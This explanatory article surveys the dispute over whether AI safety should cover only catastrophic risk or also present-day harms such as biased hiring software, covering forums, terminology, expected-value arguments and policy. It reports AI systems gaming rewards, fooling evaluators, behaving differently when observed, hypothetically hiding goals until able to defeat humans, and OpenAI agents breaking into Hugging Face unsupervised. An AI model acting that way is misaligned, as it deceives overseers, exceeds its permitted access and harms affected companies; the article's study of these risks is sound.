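# Present-day harms in AI safety communities: the dispute over scope, and how forums moderate contentious topics

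## The two groups, their terms and the forums where they argue

AI safety is the research field and movement that grew up around risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), in particular the risk that people build a system more capable than themselves and lose control of it. Its members have never settled how much else belongs in it. For example, a company's software for sorting job applications might learn from the company's past hiring to mark down women. If an employee posted about this on an online forum whose regulars worry mainly about human extinction, members could disagree about whether the post was on topic.

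Many of those regulars would refer the employee to the neighbouring field of AI ethics, which centres on fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI systems in use. Outsiders often treat "AI ethics" and "AI safety" as synonyms. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did so until 2022, when he took leave from the University of Texas to work on safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. That November, he told an audience that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) recounts this in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and thinks Aaronson exaggerated, but by less than one would hope.

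On a forum, "off topic" can mean several things. Moderators may forbid the subject, or they may allow it but reject a particular post as badly argued. A post may also be published but get little attention because few readers care about its subject, such as hiring software. An author who gets no response cannot easily tell which of these happened.

### What the terms cover

Present-day harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance, fraud, unsafe chatbots and lost jobs. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026 guide to the factions, gives a longer list of AI ethicists' concerns, including exploited workers, environmental damage from data centres, autonomous weapons and the concentration of power among technology companies. Autonomous weapons and concentrated power fit the label loosely, since either could also lead to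 catastrophe.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or social collapse. Existential risk is the most extreme kind, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity would be catastrophic but probably not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might be existential even if it killed few people. The EA Forum's *Existential risk* page uses a broader definition, based on the long-term potential of "life" rather than of humanity alone.

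People often call the same contrast "near-term" versus "long-term", but Häggström wants to drop those terms. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published what he regards as the most ambitious forecast of its time, with a median date for transformative AI about three decades away. Since then, estimates have often fallen below ten years. Even if those estimates are wrong, "long-term" is an odd name for something that many leading experts think may happen this decade.

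Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Whether the hiring software fits this definition of an alignment failure depends on what the company wanted. If the company wanted the best applicants and got a copy of its old prejudices, the software failed to do what its designers intended, which looks like a small alignment failure. If the company was content with its old habits, the software did what its owners wanted, and the wrong is not an alignment failure. Some writers use the word more broadly. Texas Public Radio describes alignment as making AI systems reflect human values and keep to safety rules, and by that definition the software fails either way. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a 2021 guide by the staff of the AI Alignment Forum, a site for specialists, limits the subject to "transformatively powerful" AI, which excludes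 a program that sorts CVs.

Part of the dispute is over what "AI safety" covers. The EA Forum's *AI safety* page defines it as "studying and reducing the existential risks posed by advanced artificial intelligence". Anyone who accepts that definition would answer no to the employee's question. Häggström also describes the field as focused on existential risk, but he treats its difference from AI ethics as mostly one of emphasis.

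Many researchers fit neither camp. Häggström, a mathematician, says his intellectual contributions have been mostly in AI safety, while his work in AI ethics has been mainly teaching and sitting on committees. He notes that other writers have long stressed the grey areas between the fields, and he finds the continuity especially clear in research on large language models, which power chatbots. Texas Public Radio lists another group, "AI as a Normal Technology", whose members reject both the utopian and the dystopian stories about AI. Effective accelerationists, who want faster development and less regulation, belong to neither the safety camp nor the ethics camp.

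### Four forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started LessWrong in early 2009. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that he and the economist Robin Hanson mainly wrote. By 2015 activity had dropped to a fraction of its peak, according to the history of the site on the EA Forum. Oliver Habryka founded a team in 2017 to revive the site, and they relaunched it late that year. In 2021 the same people reorganised as Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which still runs LessWrong among other projects.

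On their welcome page, the staff of LessWrong describe a community for improving human reasoning and decision-making, with essays on history, biology, economics, relationships and hundreds of other topics. They give several reasons for the large amount of AI material: the study of minds overlaps with the study of good reasoning, the site started with Yudkowsky's writings, and many members concluded years ago that AI would matter enormously for humanity's future. Readers who want less AI material can use a filter to reduce it. The forum's stated purpose does not rule out a post about hiring software, though the staff say they are themselves "predominantly motivated by trying to cause powerful AI outcomes to be good".

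Of the 558 users who answered the site's 2023 survey, three quarters were cisgender men. Most were between 25 and 35, almost half lived in the United States, and most worked in computing, engineering or other technical fields. Surveys of this kind probably describe committed users better than casual readers.

The AI Alignment Forum is much narrower. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, the LessWrong team opened a trial version on 10 July 2018 and the full site on 29 October, to replace an older site called the Agent Foundations Forum. The founders said their first priority was averting catastrophic outcomes from unaligned AI. The forum shares a codebase and a database with LessWrong, and a member or an administrator can promote a LessWrong post so that it appears on both sites. In 2021 only about 50 to 100 people could post there without review. They worked at organisations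 such as DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI or collaborated with them, and the forum's staff warned that even a job in alignment research did not guarantee membership. An independent board, with representatives of the major alignment organisations, oversees big decisions. The intended readers are working researchers and people who hope to join them.

The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. It began with global poverty, and many of its thinkers have since turned to existential risks, including AI. According to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Forum* page, the site launched in 2014 with material from an earlier group blog, and a rebuilt version followed in 2018. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the movement's local groups and conferences, runs the site. By August 2022 the centre had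 received over $34.7 million from the funder Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Effective Altruism* page. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also funds work on AI and biosecurity.

The readership partly overlaps with that of LessWrong. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 664 of 3,060 respondents (21.7%) called themselves effective altruists. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% of respondents had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, but that share had fallen to 8.2% by 2020.

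r/ControlProblem is a community on Reddit, the general discussion site, where volunteer moderators look after each subject. "Control problem" is an older name for the question of how people could keep an AI system more intelligent than themselves beneficial, and the moderators present it as a problem that could lead to extinction if nobody solves it. The community had roughly 21,800 subscribers around the end of 2024. Its threads from that period come from a wider public than the Alignment Forum's. A film-maker wanted help with a realistic AI disaster for a screenplay, and another user asked why a system that understands everyday figures of speech would take an order for paperclips literally. For technical research, the moderators point readers to the Alignment Forum.

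### From cleaning robots to a resignation

In June 2016, before the public argument over scope sharpened in 2023, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential attempt to ground AI safety in everyday problems. They framed the subject through accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of a real-world system. Their running example was a cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, switch off its camera so that it sees no mess and earns its reward, or try out a wet mop on an electrical socket. It might also carry habits from an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous. Its owners might lack the time to check every judgement it makes about what to throw away.

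None of this requires superintelligence, an AI system more capable than humans in every area, and the six researchers argued that extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They listed fairness and privacy as related problems, separate from accidents, so they did not simply treat AI ethics as part of safety. The hiring software is hard to classify this way, because a designer who wanted fair selection and got discrimination has had something very like an accident.

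On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk. The letter's concerns included propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as the loss of control over civilisation.

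The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper that warned about the costs and biases of large language models. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the paper and had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left Google in 2020 in a dispute over that work. She and three co-writers, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, responded to the letter within days. They objected that it focused on imagined future minds and overlooked harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the taking of data. They asked regulators to require transparency and accountability.

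Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It named no present-day harms. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which Amodei now leads. Häggström writes that the two appeals brought a surge of complaints from the ethics side that talk of doomsday was crowding out concern for today's harms. This is the distraction argument, the claim that talk of existential risk takes attention, money or regulation away from present-day harms.

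The dispute reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Texas Public Radio dates the resignation to 8 September; a post reproduced in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) is dated the 9th, probably because of the time difference with London. Coxon wrote that the developers of AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, that post had more than 125 million views. Coxon said he had left after four months at Anthropic, before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value.

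Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Hubinger also said current models do not threaten extinction, and that Coxon told CNN the worst they can do is perhaps hack into something and damage infrastructure.

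That last possibility had just become real. In July, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, without alerting any human. Coxon called such events "warning shots". An attack on a real company is a present-day harm by any ordinary reading, but it is also the kind of unsupervised behaviour that people who fear catastrophe had predicted. This makes it hard to place in a debate where people sort harms into current and future ones.

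The dispute spread well beyond researchers. Amodei and other chief executives called for a slowdown, and the Trump administration targeted effective altruism, with the Defense Department posting "Americanism, not effective altruism". Critics of the extinction claims also objected. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay dated 7 October 2026 for the British magazine Prospect, Philip Ball complained that journalists had barely questioned where those claims come from and that the AI industry had set the terms of the debate. He quoted Bender, one of the four who had answered the pause letter three years earlier, on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

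People in these disputes take three main positions on scope. Supporters of a narrow scope want AI safety to cover only catastrophic risk and leave present-day harms to other fields. Those who put present-day harms first say the damage AI already does deserves more attention, money and regulation than catastrophic risk does. Advocates of a single field want AI safety to cover both.

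## The case for keeping AI safety to catastrophic risk

Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* for the news site Semafor, reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky wants one name for the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for making banks' AI systems lend fairly. People who agree with Yudkowsky can still think unfair lending is a serious wrong, and few of them ask AI ethicists to do less. They argue that extinction would be far worse than any present-day harm, that fewer people were trying to prevent it, that preventing it requires different engineering, and that a term that covers everything stops being useful. A reader can accept some of these arguments and reject others.

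### Comparing the stakes

About 8 billion people are alive today. If a research programme lowers the chance of AI killing all of them by 1 in 100,000, its expected value is 80,000 lives saved, which is an average over everything that might happen. The programme almost certainly saves nobody, but there is a tiny chance that it saves everybody. By expected value, it is 80 times better than a programme that is sure to save 1,000 people, perhaps by correcting faulty diagnostic software in hospitals. The two programmes are equal if the first lowers the risk by 1 in 8 million. If it lowers the risk by only 1 in 10 million, it saves 800 expected lives and is worse than the second.

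Nobody can measure which side of that line a piece of research falls on. People can also easily confuse the size of the risk with how much the research would reduce it. Many people put the chance of extinction in the next 50 years at about 1 in 10 million. *The case for reducing existential risks*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing careers, argues that this must be too low because the risk from natural threats alone is higher. That may well be right, but a large risk can still be very hard to reduce.

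Published cost-effectiveness figures can be less certain than they look. The EA Forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* put the cost of general work against existential risk at $125 to $1,250 per life saved. A commenter traced the figures to a proposal about how much donors should be willing to pay to reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points, which does not show that anyone can achieve that reduction at that price.

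Some critics consider any probability of AI doom invalid. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks speakers' views on AI risk into chains of reasoning, records two who argue that the scenarios depend on unknown mechanisms or assume intentions that machines cannot have. But funders who refuse to name a number still have to choose, and anyone who funds the hospital programme to save the most lives is acting as if the cut in risk were smaller than 1 in 8 million.

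In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even small cuts in existential risk have enormous expected value. He counted people who do not exist yet, which makes the case much less sensitive to the probabilities involved. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, the future holds 10 quadrillion lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then save an expected 100 million lives, compared with 80 if only people alive today are counted.

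In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill thought that even a highly conservative assessment would put the chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction at 0.1% or more over the coming century. They relied on expert opinion, including a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5%. They conceded that there was "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. In the economic model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove an almost negligible long-run risk of extinction. The result is strongest when the planner discounts the future very little and AI makes the economy grow fast.

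Many people do not accept that future lives count in this way. They think it is good to make people happy but not especially good to create more happy people. If the people who would have lived those 10 quadrillion lives are never born, they see no victim. They still think extinction would be terrible, but mainly because 8 billion people would die.

Others object to basing decisions on tiny probabilities. If we always maximize expected value, even a tiny chance of a large enough future can outweigh any certain good, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. In Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a 0.01% chance that humans settle the Milky Way adds far more expected lives than any more modest scenario, so they also test their argument on much smaller futures. Some critics would instead change the decision rule to give less weight to very unlikely outcomes or to gambles with unknown odds.

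Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that future people count and that expected value is the right guide, but he disputes the arithmetic. Surviving Bostrom's billion years means surviving 10 million centuries. For the chance of that to reach 1 in 100 million, the risk of extinction must stay below about two in a million in each century. Many longtermists, who give priority to the far future, put the risk in this century at 15 to 20%. Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk therefore requires the risk per century to fall by a factor of roughly 100,000 and stay there, and people alive today have little control over centuries so far away.

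At a constant risk of 20%, humanity could also expect to survive only about four more centuries, however long the Earth stayed habitable. Preventing extinction this century would then protect a few centuries of people instead of a billion years of them. The larger estimate would apply again if the risk soon falls permanently to a very low level. Some longtermists believe it will, but this is a further assumption about the distant future.

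The stakes argument is hardest to dismiss when it leaves out future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the kind of cost-benefit test that US agencies use for road safety. They judge that a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion over a decade, would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine. The package would therefore save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after a steep discount for the ten-year wait.

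The weak point is again the size of the estimated reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like this one and to accept that the package would avert a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call their AI risk estimates the most speculative of the three. At most about $10 billion of the money would go to AI, so little can be inferred from the total about what AI research alone would achieve.

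Passing a government's cost-benefit test is also easier than saving lives as cheaply as the best charities do. Worldwide, the package saves at least 5 million expected lives, at up to $80,000 each. Thorstad quotes an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. Shulman and Thornley think the package would more realistically cut risk by 0.5 percentage points, but each life saved would still cost about $16,000. Unless the AI measures are much more cost-effective than the rest of the package, a donor who wants to save as many living people as possible should buy bed nets.

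### How neglected the problem is

One commenter in the EA Forum discussion guessed that extra donations against existential risk now achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion dollars did. This is the idea behind neglectedness, the amount of work still undone relative to the resources already devoted to a problem. The tenth researcher on a subject can usually find something important that nobody has tried, which is harder for the ten-thousandth.

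In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill called the safety of superintelligent AI "extremely neglected". They knew of only one major foundation that made it a key focus, Open Philanthropy, which was spending less than $30 million a year on it. They treated neglect as crucial to their case, and were not sure their conclusion would still hold if a tenth of the world's economic output already went to the best long-term projects. Bias and other present-day harms, meanwhile, had advocates in technology ethics, law and civil rights groups.

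By one rough count, the field has since grown from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. The number of technical researchers doubled to about 600, and the number of people in policy, governance and advocacy grew from 100 to 500. The count leaves out many academics who work on safety but don't call it that. It also includes some people whom a narrow definition would exclude, such as staff at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which do much of their work on present-day harms.

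The number of conference papers has grown faster. In 2019, three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 9 papers on AI safety, or 0.3% of the total. The two that have announced their 2026 papers accepted 999, or 8.3%. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract and put fairness and ethics in a separate class, so the rise is not relabelled bias research. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available text had a visible link to the old community, through a known safety organisation or funder.

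"Extremely neglected" is therefore out of date for the field as a whole, though it may still fit particular problems within it. Across all eight years, 657 of the papers were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Only 34 were about scheming and deception, and 9 were about control, which tries to limit the damage an AI system can do even if it works against its operators. Much research on these subjects appears outside the big conferences, so the real gap is probably smaller. Nobody scored the other papers for relevance to extinction, so many of them may have little bearing on it.

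Neglect is also an odd basis for deciding what a field covers. It is a reason to send the next researcher or dollar to one problem over another, and that reason weakens as people act on it. If AI safety excluded bias because bias had enough advocates, the field's scope would have to change whenever attention shifted between problems.

### A different technical problem

The engineering argument does not depend on how many people work on each problem. To check the hiring software for bias, the company could feed it pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. It could then retrain the software on corrected data and repeat the test. This doesn't require anyone to understand the software's inner workings, but the testers must be able to recognise a bad decision, and the software must behave in use as it did in the test.

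An AI system more capable than its overseers might meet neither condition. Shulman and Thornley list early examples from simple systems. Camera trickery made human evaluators believe a robot hand was completing its task when it was not. Another system avoided a penalty for reproducing by behaving differently under observation. In a video game, a model that had learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of the stage kept heading right after researchers moved the coin. These failures did little damage because people could switch the systems off or change the rewards. Shulman and Thornley fear an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most kinds of work. With almost any goal, it would have reason to perform well in training and hide that goal until it could defeat any human response. If that happened, the system could pass a bias test perfectly and still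 be dangerous.

Nate Soares of MIRI, following Yudkowsky, calls an AGI safe if its release has at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This standard is far lower than any regulator would accept for an aircraft, but Soares chose it because he thinks current methods are nowhere near meeting it. He also thinks a team that could reduce the risk to 50% could probably reduce it much further fairly easily. His definition also requires the system to be powerful enough to help end the period of danger, because an AI that does nothing useful is easy to make safe.

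By Soares's standard, the hiring software is already safe, and an AGI that never hired a woman would be too. This shows how different the two problems can be, but also a drawback of using "safe" so narrowly. A commenter on *Don’t Call It AI Alignment*, an EA Forum post, points out that people will feel misled if a speaker who is thinking only of extinction calls an AI "safe" while it kills people every day.

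One reply to the engineering argument is that the dangerous system may never arrive. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the claim that AI systems with many different goals will all seek power because power is useful. He grants that power, like money, is useful for many goals. But the usefulness of money does not mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To support the fear of extinction, one must show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

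Thorstad thinks the standard examples fall well short of this. Many come from very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests with them. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, it rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. That is weak evidence of how a model will behave, because it can give a good answer in a chat and still act badly when it works on its own. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face this July, but that was far less than an attempt to rule the world, and Thorstad's demand for a stronger argument is reasonable.

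People inside the field have also questioned whether the problem is mainly technical. David Krueger, an AI professor who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, told an audience of researchers that year that safety is expensive and benefits everybody, so no company has enough reason to pay for it. Keeping a human in charge of each decision, for example, gets harder and more expensive as AI systems do more. Krueger (2023) applied this argument to existential safety in *Sociotechnical AI safety*. *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues more broadly that nobody can tell whether technical research will help or hurt humanity without some idea of how companies, governments and individuals will use the results. For instance, whether an AI that reliably obeys its user does good or harm depends on what the user wants.

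Bias and extinction remain different problems despite these replies. A race between companies to build AGI is a social problem, but fairer hiring software would do nothing to slow it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out an argument meant to connect the two problems. Its premise is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human frailty, meaning the failings of the people involved. On this view, society has good reason to reduce those failings anyway, and technology ethics already works on them, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

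The last step of the argument holds only if the failings that ethics work corrects are also the ones that would lead to catastrophe. If human failings are necessary for disaster, removing all of them would prevent it, but ordinary reforms will remove only some. A careful, well-meaning team could still build a system that it cannot control, because nobody has worked out how to control it.

### What happened to the word "safety"

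People who want "AI safety" to have a narrow meaning also object to using one name for both problems, because they say the term has already lost that meaning once. In a two-part LessWrong post, online by 9 April 2026, Krueger writes that people worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015, partly to make their concern respectable. But it could also cover more ordinary aims, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing, and he cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example of this broadening.

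Researchers then distinguished "short-term safety" from "long-term safety". The short-term label grouped fairness and accountability with self-driving cars, although the people working on them had little to do with one another. The long-term label implied that extinction was a distant worry, which Krueger never believed. Some people switched to "AI existential safety" to stop the dilution. Others preferred "alignment", which, according to Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, began as a name for the hard technical problem of building an AI that people can trust not to turn against them. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger still described "alignment" as the more specific term for work on existential risk.

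The word "alignment" broadened as well. People began to use it for getting today's chatbots to follow instructions, and a researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite a few years earlier. By 2023 Yudkowsky and others were using the half-joking term "AI notkilleveryoneism", which chatbot companies were unlikely to adopt. MIRI (2023) used the new term in a post, with "alignment" in brackets after it as a translation. The term did not catch on widely. Some people who worry about AI also dislike it because they are not confident that a misaligned system would kill literally everyone.

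The community has never agreed on a replacement. Soares prefers "alignment" to "safety" because he wants AI to bring about a very good future and sees avoiding disaster as only part of that. *Don't call it AI alignment* argues that "AI safety" is the better name, because what matters is keeping AI under human control, and matching its values to human ones is relatively unimportant. Since people within the community disagree about the name, it is hard to blame AI ethicists for most of the confusion.

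Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, disputes that the term ever belonged to people concerned with extinction. She told Albergotti that academic researchers and technology companies' trust and safety teams had developed the subject first, with a broad definition that others were now trying to narrow. Albergotti's own account is closer to Yudkowsky's. He writes that for most of the previous decade a small group used the term for catastrophic risks, while people who studied bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in separate fields. *Concrete Problems* doesn't fit either account well, since it covered everyday accidents but listed fairness and privacy as separate concerns. Krueger's account seems the most plausible, partly because it is awkward for his own side, implying that the people who now complain that the term is vague helped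 to make it so.

By early 2024, the broad use of "AI safety" had become a political concern. That March, a panel of the committee that advises the White House on AI discussed what the term should include. One attendee told Albergotti of a fear that a broad definition would mix disputes over content moderation with uncontroversial work, such as keeping AI from helping people make bioweapons, and that conservatives might then equate "AI safety" with "woke AI". Google's Gemini had recently produced images of America's founding fathers as Black, which critics could now blame on "safety". Yudkowsky suspected that researchers on AI bias were broadening the term on purpose to stop work on preventing human extinction, but he called this a guess and gave no evidence.

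Albergotti compared the broad definition to asking the US workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions, which is more than any single body could do well. That is a good argument for separate agencies, but it does not settle what a research field or a forum should discuss. Nelson thought a broad definition could attract both political parties because it included teenagers' mental health and fraud against the elderly.

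On 14 February 2025, the UK government announced that its AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would study how AI might help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

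Peter Kyle, the minister in charge, explained the decision to the chair of a parliamentary committee ten days later. Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He added that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves, as opposed to their misuse.

This was a partial victory for a narrow scope. The institute dropped bias but took on more work on fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also present-day harms. Its new scope covered crime and national security but not fairness. The change may also have been smaller than the headlines suggested. The institute's chair said it had focused on security from the start, and Nelson had complained a year earlier that the British idea of safety was too narrow.

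Critics still thought the change mattered. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that specialists worried the government was turning from safety towards national security, and quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute as "deeply concerned". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) objected to the new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory and warned that advanced AI could itself endanger national security because it is vulnerable to cyber-attack.

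Neither the press release nor Kyle's letter mentions a fear of looking partisan. But Krueger, who was a founding research director of the British institute, says some of the rebranding as "AI security" happened because the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry tied "safety" to "wokeness" to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. On his account, the people who feared a partisan label in 2024 were largely right. But a narrow focus has not kept anyone out of politics either. When the administration attacked effective altruism in September 2026, it was attacking a movement known for worrying about extinction, and the attack had little to do with bias.

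## The case for putting present-day harms first

People who put present-day harms first would have kept bias on the British institute's list, because biased software already hurts people. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna gave a longer list of the dangers of AI products on sale in 2023, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, defamation, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that leaves workers underpaid. They called these "the real threat of artificial intelligence" and dismissed rogue machines as a fantasy.

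Others in this camp take extinction risk seriously but think it gets too much attention, or they distrust the companies that talk about it. Rebutting one of these arguments often doesn't answer the others.

### Documented harms and a chain of assumptions

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues make a detailed, evidence-based case for putting present-day harms first. Three of the four are academics in Montreal, and the other is a vice president at Google. They point out that researchers have studied what face recognition and faked video do to people today and have proposed remedies, while nobody has studied a superintelligence and experts disagree about whether one is possible. They also argue that unknowns multiply the further ahead anyone forecasts, which makes plans based on such forecasts impractical.

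Richards and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that someone does build an AI more intelligent than humans. A common argument is that such an AI would wipe out humans, as humans have wiped out less intelligent species. They reply that intelligence has not been the deciding factor in extinctions. In the Late Devonian period, plants spread and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped to kill three quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. This example is less comforting than they intend, because the plants did enormous damage without any plan.

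When one species does exterminate another, they say, it competes for the same resources, hunts or over-consumes its victims, or ruins their environment. They argue that none of these applies to AI:

- AI depends on people for its resources. People mine the metals, build the power plants and chip factories, and lay the cables. A superintelligence would presumably notice this and keep them alive. It could do without them only if the whole supply chain ran itself, and robotics was advancing much more slowly than software.
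- AI has no body with which to hunt anyone. It could kill huge numbers of people if governments gave it control of weapons of mass destruction, but that would also be dangerous with a much less intelligent system.
- AI's carbon emissions were tiny compared with those of computing as a whole, and people decide whether to build more data centres.

Richards and colleagues call each step towards a self-sufficient AI a checkpoint, a moment when people could see the danger growing and step in. A superintelligence might instead persuade people to build its power plants or fire its weapons. The researchers would prepare for that by fighting the manipulation that scammers already carry out with AI because, in their view, speculating about a superintelligence's tactics produces no concrete defence.

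These are good reasons to doubt that AI could kill everyone soon, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could do so eventually. Companies have commercial reasons to automate mines and factories whether or not anyone fears extinction. An AI system that needed people for another 30 years would have a reason to cooperate during that time, but might not afterward.

Checkpoints also work only if somebody is watching. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on the Hugging Face break-in. She noted that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the system a route to the internet, and that staff could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. She argued that the AI was not out of control and that OpenAI's security was poor. But this was also a checkpoint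 that the people in charge missed.

For a rogue AI to cause extinction, someone must build a superintelligence, it must gain control of weapons or an automated economy, it must act against people, and people must fail to stop it. If each step has a 1 in 10 chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 1 in 10,000. If each has a 1 in 2 chance, it is about 6%. Richards and colleagues call this kind of extinction "extremely unlikely" but give no number, and their evidence is not enough to determine which figure is closer.

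Ball complains that Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of catastrophe seems to have no basis. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* asks people who make such estimates to explain their assumptions and how the catastrophe would come about. That is a fair demand, but people who say the chance is negligible should meet it too.

Richards and colleagues also doubt that anyone can measure intelligence on a single scale. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar objection. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word. If later models keep improving, they will at some point be more intelligent than people. This deals with the complaint that the idea is too vague to use, but not with the point about mines and factories, since even a highly intelligent system needs someone to make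 its chips.

Bender and Hanna relied on the stronger claim that language models cannot reason and are like "enormous Magic 8 Balls", the toy that gives random answers. This claim looks much less plausible now that agents built on such models have broken into a real company. But their list of harms does not depend on it, because even a crude system can cause a wrongful arrest.

Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritising extinction risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. The wager raises the problem of fanaticism again, with an infinite loss in place of an enormous future. They are right to reject that reasoning, but some arguments about extinction, such as Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test, do not use it.

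They also point out that governments spend little on deflecting asteroids, although a large one could end humanity. But a large asteroid strike is known to be unlikely, while the two sides disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is unlikely.

Their last argument was that AI researchers who really believed extinction was plausible would want all AI research to stop, yet most of them carried on working. This was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now. Jacob Coxon has since resigned, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who quit a team designing faster AI chips because he thought progress was already too fast. Several chief executives have called for a slowdown. Most researchers are still working, but that doesn't necessarily mean they are unconcerned, since people often keep jobs that worry them.

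### The distraction argument

Even if Richards and colleagues are wrong and the chance of extinction is a few per cent, talking about it could do harm if it took attention from everything else. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made this argument to Axios in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026). He agreed that people should worry about the apocalypse, but said he was worried about "1,000 other things" that were already going to happen. His main example was work, where he wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to help employees instead of replacing them. He said that if the public panic is all about AI killing everyone, nobody will be able to talk about anything else.

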